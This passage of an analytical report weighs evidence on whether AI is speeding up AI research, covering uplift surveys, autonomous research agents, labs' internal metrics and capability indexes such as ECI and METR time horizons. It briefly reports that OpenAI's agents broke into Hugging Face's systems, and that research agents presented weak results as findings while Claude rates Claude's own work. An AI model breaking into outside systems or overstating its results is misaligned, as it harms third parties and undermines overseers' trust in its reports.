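METR's staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR's best guess is that they knew about the first trial and adjusted their estimates for it, though they may have adjusted too much, or their work may suit AI less well. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount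 of productive work, and METR thought that person's gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI, which would bias the sample.

Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3x. This is close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at about that time, when AI was slowing them down. The survey answer may still be right, since the two groups did different work, but its agreement with the developers' beliefs doesn't support it.

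Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff in August 2025, then fewer than 20 for each of the system cards (its published reports on new models) for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. Anthropic asked how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. That wording should exclude cases like the website, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now. Anthropic itself expects the true figure was somewhat lower than 4x, because many respondents may not have considered such details carefully. By October 2026, answers to informal polls on Slack, the company's internal chat system, had reached about 12x.

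People may overstate their own uplift for several reasons. Some developers in METR's first trial said that the work took less effort with AI, which is easy to mistake for being faster. People remember the bug that AI fixed in a minute better than the hour they spent correcting it. After months of relying on AI, they can also only guess how long the work would now take without it. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's account, hadn't written any code by hand for about five months.

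Surveys can still show change over time. If people always overstated their uplift by the same factor, the ratio between one year's estimate and the next would still be correct. Dividing by the factor of 1.5 from METR's first trial turns 4x into 2.7x and 12x into 8x, which is still a threefold rise. But the factor probably isn't constant. People who have relied on AI for longer know less about working without it, and an informal poll may reach different people or ask a different question. The rise from 4x to 12x is good evidence that Anthropic's staff noticed a large improvement, but weak evidence that their uplift tripled.

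METR, which has also criticised the survey evidence in one of Anthropic's risk reports, recommends that surveys ask about value rather than speed. It also recommends asking managers, who may judge the gain less generously than the people they manage. METR wants to survey the same participants again. The median respondent in its survey predicted a 2.5x gain in value by March 2027, and METR could compare that prediction with what participants report then.

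Even accurate answers would measure uplift, not research acceleration. To convert uplift to acceleration, Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. It assumes that computing power stays the same and multiplies the speed of research by researcher uplift to the power of 0.55. By this rule, a true uplift of 4x would make research about 2.1 times as fast, and a true uplift of 12x about 3.9 times as fast.

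### Agents working alone

If agents could carry out whole research projects, a laboratory would depend much less on how fast its staff can work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to do the research and write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for chips. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

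Both sets of authors rejected the agent's paper, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed ideas much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

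Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues accepted the lack of blinding because blind peer review has worse problems. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the successes. Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent: when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. In a repeat on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, failed in almost all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with other models, including Claude Opus 5.

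The experiment shows that these agents couldn't replace a research team, but a laboratory can have them do the engineering while people make the judgements. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, as Kwa assumes, then by Amdahl's law handing over all of it could at most double the speed of a project. The actual gain would depend on how long people spend explaining the task and checking the work, which Kirgis and colleagues didn't measure.

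Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a research agent from the company Weco AI that rewrites its own code. It proposes a change, tests the new version on a set of AI research tasks, and keeps the versions that do best on hidden evaluations. The next round starts from what it kept. The strongest version matched or beat a human-engineered research agent on four benchmarks not used for selection, including one in weather forecasting. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), the system ran for eight days, while experts had tuned the other agent by hand for two years.

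AIDE² is an example of recursive self-improvement in the loose sense. It improves the tools and instructions around a language model. These help the model do better research but don't by themselves produce a more capable model. The ratio of two years to eight days doesn't measure how much research sped up, because it leaves out the cost of computing and any human work that went into the starting code, and because a higher benchmark score isn't the same as faster progress in the field.

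In a project published in April 2026, Anthropic had its agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety research. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, but the agents designed every experiment.

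The result doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person, because the agents had far more time. Two researchers working 40 hours each would have had 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. But at about $22 per agent hour, a laboratory can afford many hours of agent work.

Anthropic calls this project open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues class it with tasks that a computer can score. Having a score probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Anthropic's agents could try one idea after another and keep whatever raised the score, while the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to judge for themselves whether they had answered the question. The method Anthropic's agents found didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so it isn't clear that closing four times as much of the gap sped up development of the company's next model.

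## What AI laboratories report about their own research

Laboratories also record the daily work of their staff and AI agents, but each laboratory decides what to count and often uses its own AI to rate the work.

### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026, Anthropic could trace to Claude more than 80% of the lines added to its production code, up from a few percent before it released Claude Code in February 2025. People typed only some of the remaining lines, which also include code from Claude that the tracing missed and code generated by ordinary programs. The 80% figure leaves out scripts and experimental code, which matter a lot in research. The company's leaders put Claude's share at 90% or more when these are included.

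The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that engineer used to merge 100 lines a day, nearly all typed by hand, the total would now be 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, 160 lines would remain, but engineers who have handed over most of their coding are unlikely to type more than they used to. If they still typed 100 lines, Claude's share would be 87.5%. The eightfold increase and the 80% share may not cover exactly the same code, but together they suggest that 80% is too low.

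The same arithmetic shows why AI's share of code is a poor guide to output. If people write as much as before and AI adds the rest, a share of 80% means five times as much code and 90% means ten times as much. If AI only replaces what people would have typed, its share can reach 90% with no increase in the total amount of code.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also gives the baseline as 2024 in one passage and as 2021 to 2025 in another, which matters because output was already rising in 2025. The data are better evidence of what caused the rise than of its size. Code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, although the company was growing. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Because output had been flat for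 four years, it is reasonable to assume that it would have stayed about the same without AI.

The quality of the code is harder to judge. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, thought that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. Claude now automatically reviews every proposed change. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

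Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. As with the academic's website, the time saved overstates the gain, although fewer errors clearly have some value.

### How often Claude succeeds

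Anthropic also has a Claude model judge its staff's sessions with Claude Code. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. On the most open-ended of four levels of task, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that the company says would normally take two to three days.

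In an earlier analysis, Anthropic found a similar trend using different measures. From August to December 2025, the success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times a person stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

These rates depend on both Claude's ability and the tasks people give it. The success rate can rise without any change in the model as staff learn what Claude does well, and it can fall as they try more ambitious tasks. People also make fewer corrections if they stop checking the work. Fixed tests avoid these problems. In one test, where Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model, the average speedup rose from 3x to 52x in about a year. But fixed tests need a clear score, which open-ended work lacks.

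### Choosing the next step in a research project

Agents that do most of the coding still need someone to decide what to try next. To test whether Claude could make these decisions, Anthropic used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark.

In each session, the company found a moment when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

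Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. A second researcher exactly as good as the first, given the same 129 moments, wouldn't repeat all of the first one's mistakes, and so would probably also win quite often. Without knowing how often, it's impossible to say what score would mean that Claude's judgement is as good as a person's.

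To check whether the judge simply favours Claude, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it evidently doesn't always favour Claude.

The two results together give a rough idea of how Claude would do on a more ordinary mixture of decisions. If a fraction d of a researcher's decisions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, then

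$$\text{Claude's win rate} = 0.64\,d + 0.20\,(1-d)$$

If researchers choose badly in one decision out of ten, Claude wins about 24% of the time. They would have to choose badly in 68% of cases for Claude to win half the time. These estimates assume that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview and that the two sets represent all decisions. Neither assumption is certain, but the conclusion would hold even if both numbers were quite far off.

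The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure because both models were tested on the same 129 moments. The difference is about 17 moments, or roughly two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. Anthropic regards it as an early signal that models are getting better at the judgements research depends on. However, the judge only compared proposals, and nobody carried out Claude's to see whether they worked. The researchers were also working with Claude at the time, so their choices don't show what people would do without AI.

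### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper also includes measures of how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would notice a problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy a solution, all by itself.

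Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. So a person still directed Claude closely in about two thirds of the work.

The company had its own models produce the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A Claude model might overrate Claude's contribution. The records could also skew an unbiased model's ratings, because an agent leaves a full log of its work, while a researcher who solves a problem on the walk home may leave no record of it.

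The work may also have changed less abruptly than a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. Many tasks could have been just short of AL4 in February, so that a modest improvement raised them all to that level at once. New work can also raise the share without changing how existing work is done. Suppose AI leads one of a laboratory's 100 tasks, and staff then give it another 34 to lead that they would never have done themselves. AI then leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, even though nothing has changed in the original 100.

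Even if the index were a share of the hours the work used to take, it wouldn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35x. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from work at AL3, and that level measures how closely people direct Claude, not how much time it saves them.

Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. This figure shows the scale of the effort but not how much useful work each agent does. The company plans to publish the index regularly and to let outside evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company, which would help address the concern about Claude rating itself.

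### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says that it reached the goal by its own measurements, but it doesn't say what success rate a system needs to qualify. The definition could therefore fit an agent that completes three-day tasks a third of the time or one that completes them 90% of the time.

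OpenAI's published measurements mostly concern how much its researchers use agents. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Counting eight hours as a workday, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the total time agents ran was less than the time people worked.

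eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Six hours of an agent's work adds the same amount to the figure whether it leads to a dead end or a discovery. The figure also rises when people run more agents at once, even if some of them duplicate each other's work.

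A better measure is how often the agents succeed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to examine tasks whose outcome it could establish, grouped by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

That proportion leaves out failed tasks. If agents succeeded on 60% of tasks of this length, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. The interventions are consistent with the definition of an intern, who works under direction, and some may have been as small as answering a question. But these are tasks of a day or less, and the definition includes tasks of a few days, which would probably require more help. OpenAI itself says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

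Naam read the same chart of success rates as evidence that agents had hardly improved at real research, since July's results were close to the average for the year so far. OpenAI's description of a general rise is compatible with this if the rise was small or uneven. The chart might also miss real improvement. OpenAI says that researchers now delegate higher-level and longer tasks, and if the tasks within each time group have also become harder in other ways, a better agent could have the same success rate as its predecessor. The chart doesn't show which explanation is right, but OpenAI could find out by running its old and new models on one fixed sample of past tasks.

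OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by type of research activity. The amount of text grew for every type between January and August, especially for technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the total, which fits the company's statement that people still set its priorities. But a word count would understate AI's part in planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for a project can take thousands of lines.

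OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for technical support in an internal channel where they ask other teams for help. Fewer of them come to the office hours where teams help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding these. The company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. This evidence doesn't depend on a model's ratings or on how long agents run. Researchers had to wait for help from other teams, so getting it immediately from an agent probably speeds up their work, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

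OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Use of Codex, its coding agent, rose over the same period, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew a lot.

The August record is also odd because OpenAI had restricted its research after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra, then its most capable model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, and about 85% of the freed chips went to other models. Experiments on smaller models usually need fewer chips, so this shift could increase the number of experiments without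 speeding up development of the next flagship model.

### A self-improvement score without weights

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes a self-improvement score, which rose from 41.7% to 57.9%. Unlike the records above, which cover how staff use models, the score measures what a model can do in tests. It combines several results, and OpenAI hasn't published their weights.

The weights could make a large difference. Suppose a score has two parts, and a new model gains 40 points on one and nothing on the other. The score rises by 16 points if the first part has a weight of 40%, about as much as OpenAI's did, but by only 4 if the weight is 10%. Even if a laboratory chose the weights sensibly and in good faith, readers couldn't tell whether a 16-point rise reflects broad progress or a large gain on one narrow test. A 16-point rise also doesn't mean that research goes 16% faster, since the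 score has no known relation to research speed.

### Google's share of new code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google later reported that the share was 50%, and then 75%.

Google's figures cover the whole company, most of which doesn't do AI research, so they are weak evidence about Google DeepMind in particular. The way programmers use AI also changed over the period. In 2024, they mainly accepted suggestions as they typed, while an agent can now write a whole change from a short instruction. Lines written either way count as AI-generated, but programmers have much less to do when they use an agent. The tripling of the share therefore doesn't show how much human work AI saved.

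The percentage also excludes the work engineers still do. They have to decide what to build, explain it to the AI and check the result, and a change written entirely by AI can take longer to check than one they wrote themselves. One of the trials of set tasks mentioned earlier took place at Google and found a speed-up of 21%. It appeared in the same month as Pichai's figure of a quarter. That gain was modest, and a trial with today's agents would be much more useful than another update of the percentage.

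### Which quantities the laboratories measure

The laboratories' published series mostly measure AI's share of the work or a team's output, and several are really measurements of the models.

| Measurement | Latest figure | How the company obtains it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: merged code written by Claude | Over 80% | Traces lines to Claude | Share of the work |
| Anthropic: research and development that Claude leads | 26% | Claude rates work records | Share of the work |
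| Google: new code generated by AI | 75% | Company's own count | Share of the work |
| OpenAI: agent time per human workday | 3.1 workdays | Adds up running time | Labour handed to AI |
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer | 8x | Counts lines | A team's output |
| OpenAI: experiments per active experimenter | Record high in August 2026 | Counts experiments | A team's output |
| Anthropic: success in open-ended sessions | 76% | Claude judges sessions | A model's reliability |
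| OpenAI: successful 4-to-8-hour tasks with human help | Over half | AI classifier | A model's reliability |
| Anthropic: better next step than the researcher | 64% on chosen moments | Claude judges proposals | A model's judgement |
| OpenAI: self-improvement score | 57.9% | Tests with unpublished weights | A model's abilities |

The companies can't be ranked by these figures because they measure different things. Google's 75% covers new code across a much larger and more varied business, while Anthropic's 80% covers only merged lines that it can trace, so the gap isn't evidence that Google is behind. OpenAI might record a session as a success with an intervention when Anthropic would say that Claude led the task and a person supervised. Both companies also report how much they use agents, but Anthropic's 30,000 is the number of agents at a given moment and OpenAI's 3.1 workdays is a ratio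 to human labour.

Trends within one company are more reliable, as long as it keeps the same definition and the same judge. But even within one company, a newer version of Claude may rate the same work differently from an older one. The company could check for this by having the newer version re-rate the old records and having people rate a random sample of old and new records.

Both companies also stand to benefit from publishing evidence of fast research, which can attract investors and staff and support a case for regulation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company released its figures. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace days before the automation index came out. The figures may still be accurate, but both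 companies have an incentive to publish ones that look dramatic.

The series don't measure the rate of progress, and they show how much time AI saves on a given task only through examples such as the crashed training jobs. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), wrote on 5 November that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report within weeks with the company's own analysis of its speed of progress, including where it stands against the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

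## Whether AI models are improving faster

The laboratories' internal records are hard to check, but anyone can test a released model. If AI is making research much faster, models should eventually start to improve faster too. Detecting this requires a measure that covers both old and new models, and a way to tell a real change of pace from noise.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show whether models are improving faster. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks for the test to separate them. The ECI combines many benchmarks, nearly 40 when Epoch AI published *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*.

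The method comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, and assumes that

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Epoch estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit all the published scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new one scores 50% on a hard test, and neither has taken the other's test. If a third model scored 90% on the easy test and 10% on the hard one, Epoch can use its scores to work out how far apart the tests are, and so how far the new model is ahead of the old one. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

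A one-point gain on the ECI doesn't necessarily represent the same increase in ability at every level, because the size of a point depends on the formula. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increment of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If the same increase in ability earned more points near the top of the scale, steady progress would look like acceleration.

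### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a change of slope using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Only models that beat every earlier score count towards the frontier, which leaves 17 points. Epoch fits them with a line that may bend once:

$$\text{ECI}(t) = \alpha + \beta t + \delta\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

The slope is β before the date τ and β + δ after it. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for τ and chose the one that left the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. Before that date, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year, and after it by 15.5. Epoch calls this a 90% acceleration, though the two slopes give 85%.

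A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch also used two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the bend, the stricter one by a factor of 5.7, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. When Epoch repeated the analysis on resampled data, the speed-up ranged from 1.3x to 3.1x and the date of the bend from March 2023 to August 2024 (90% intervals). Progress at the frontier probably sped up, but 17 data points are too few to estimate the size or date of the change precisely.

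Epoch hadn't compared the bent line with a smooth curve, so progress might have been speeding up gradually. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It fitted each shape to the early data, checked its predictions for the following months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well.

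The fourth measure, from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and laboratories haven't concentrated on these conditions in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up in it.

### Reinforcement learning as the cause

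Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on problems from those two fields. Epoch therefore warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

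The timing also makes AI help an unlikely cause of the 2024 change. Popst points out in a comment on the Alignment Forum that the change came at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to speed up researchers. METR's first trial supports this, since AI was still slowing down experienced developers in early 2025.

If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, it may be temporary. A laboratory that uses 1% of its training computing for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold with little effect on its other training, but one that already uses half can only double it unless it buys more chips. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

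### No clear second break

No slowdown had appeared by September 2026. Using scores available on 1 September, Epoch AI found that the best models had improved by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

A calculation from published scores gives a similar result. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 135.8 in September 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150.0 eleven months later, a gain of 14.2 points in 0.90 years, or 15.8 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 1.07 years, which is also 15.8 points a year.

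The close match is partly luck. o1-preview's true score could be between 132 and 139, which would put the first slope between 12 and 20. If the first period instead starts with o1, which came out three months later and scored 142.7, the slope up to GPT-5 is only 11.5, and progress afterwards looks about 1.4 times as fast. Epoch's trend line is more reliable because it uses all the record-setting models. It predicted a score of 165.3 for early September 2026, with a range from 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra's score was well inside that range.

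The public scores are evidence against a recent second acceleration that doubled the pace of improvement across the industry, but not against a modest speed-up. If the public frontier had doubled its pace in October 2025, it would have reached about 178 by the time of Astra's release, far outside the range. A 20% speed-up would have brought it to about 168, too close to the old trend to distinguish from it.

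A straight line doesn't rule out AI help either. *METR Time Horizons* expected progress to slow as the gains from reinforcement learning ran out, and without AI help it might have.

OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The report compares this with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year, which covers a period starting almost a year earlier. Over nearly the same period as OpenAI's figure, the public ECI scores of GPT-5 and Astra show a rise of about 16 points a year, so the two indexes agree.

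### Release cadence

Many people judge the pace of AI progress by how often a new model takes the lead. GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for almost a year from March 2023. By early 2026, records lasted a few weeks. Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models can be used to compare two periods of similar length.

| Period | New records | Median time at the top | Average gain per record | Points per year |
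|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5 | 58 days | 2.7 points | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 7 | 47 days | 1.8 points | 14.9 |

Records came more often in the second period, but each was a smaller improvement, and the frontier rose at the same rate. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, much less than the uncertainty in its score. The trend towards shorter-lived records then stopped, at least for a while. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and still held the record when Epoch took its data twelve weeks later.

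Competition can shorten the time between records even if no laboratory works any faster. Suppose three companies each improve by 14 points a year and release one model a year. If they all release in January, the record changes once a year. If they spread their releases evenly, it changes every four months, but the best score still rises by 14 points a year. A single company can also set records more often by releasing a small update every two months instead of a large one every six.

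Frequent releases can also mislead a statistical test, because they add more points to the recent part of the chart. Epoch corrected for this by filling in a value for every day between records, and its conclusion about 2024 held. More frequent releases are weak evidence of research acceleration on their own, but they do help laboratories, because staff can work with each improvement sooner.

### METR's time horizons

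METR measures progress in units that are easier to grasp. To estimate a model's time horizon, it first works out how long a human expert takes on each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt them and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fits a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon isn't the time the model itself needs, or how long it can run before it fails.

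The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate, and the horizon can be much shorter at a higher rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

METR originally found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3x a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks and put the doubling time at about four months for models released since 2023 and about three months for those released since 2024, or 8x and 16x a year. The rise in ECI scores is consistent with this. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% horizon goes with about five ECI points. If the ECI rises 16 points a year, the horizon would double a little over three times a year, or about every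 four months. The two measures aren't fully independent, though, because both depend heavily on coding.

In 2026 the measure became unreliable for the longest tasks. To find the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. It had increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but this wasn't enough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. One or two more failures on the longest tasks could have moved the estimate by many hours. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and said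 its tasks couldn't give reliable figures beyond that.

So the steepest part of METR's chart was also the least certain. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might have been a statistical artefact. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that models still had plenty of room to improve at 80% success, and more at 95%, which is closer to the reliability users need.

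Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a small, biased sample of people. He draws partly on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize mistakes. These faults make it hard to say what a 12-hour horizon means at work. They affect comparisons between models less, as long as the tasks stay the same and laboratories don't get better at training specifically for such tasks.

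### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on capabilities that matter for AI research. METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated each task by how long human testers needed.

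Some capabilities have continued to improve exponentially, which appears as a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. This is rapid progress, but the exponential growth rate is not increasing.

Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own researchers' job, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, whose team had seen agents fail in the NeurIPS experiment, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

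A score of zero can hide improvement, just as a perfect score can. If no model can design a useful evaluation, a test of that skill can't show whether the latest models are closer to doing so than last year's. The new results therefore show how fast AI is improving at the kinds of work it already does fairly well, but for some of the work it does badly, they show only how well it does now. Much of AI research, such as choosing a new direction, belongs to the second group.

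Records from real work raise a similar doubt. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for skilled programmers new to the task, and someone who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave the extrapolated horizons three or four times as long as those Naam calculates.

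Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. OpenAI reports faster improvement on longer tasks, with agents' success rate rising between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both findings can be true, because a model can get much better at hard tasks while still failing one easy task in five. Neither series goes back far enough to show whether improvement on real work has sped up, and people may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

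### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

The case for a recent acceleration first drew wide attention in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company has its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which also uses internal benchmarks and covers unreleased models. AECI scores had risen in a nearly straight line until then. Placing a bend in the line at Opus 4.5 gives an increase in slope from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. Placing it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gives an increase from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. Because moving the bend by one model more than doubles the estimate of the new pace, the data can't establish that pace precisely.

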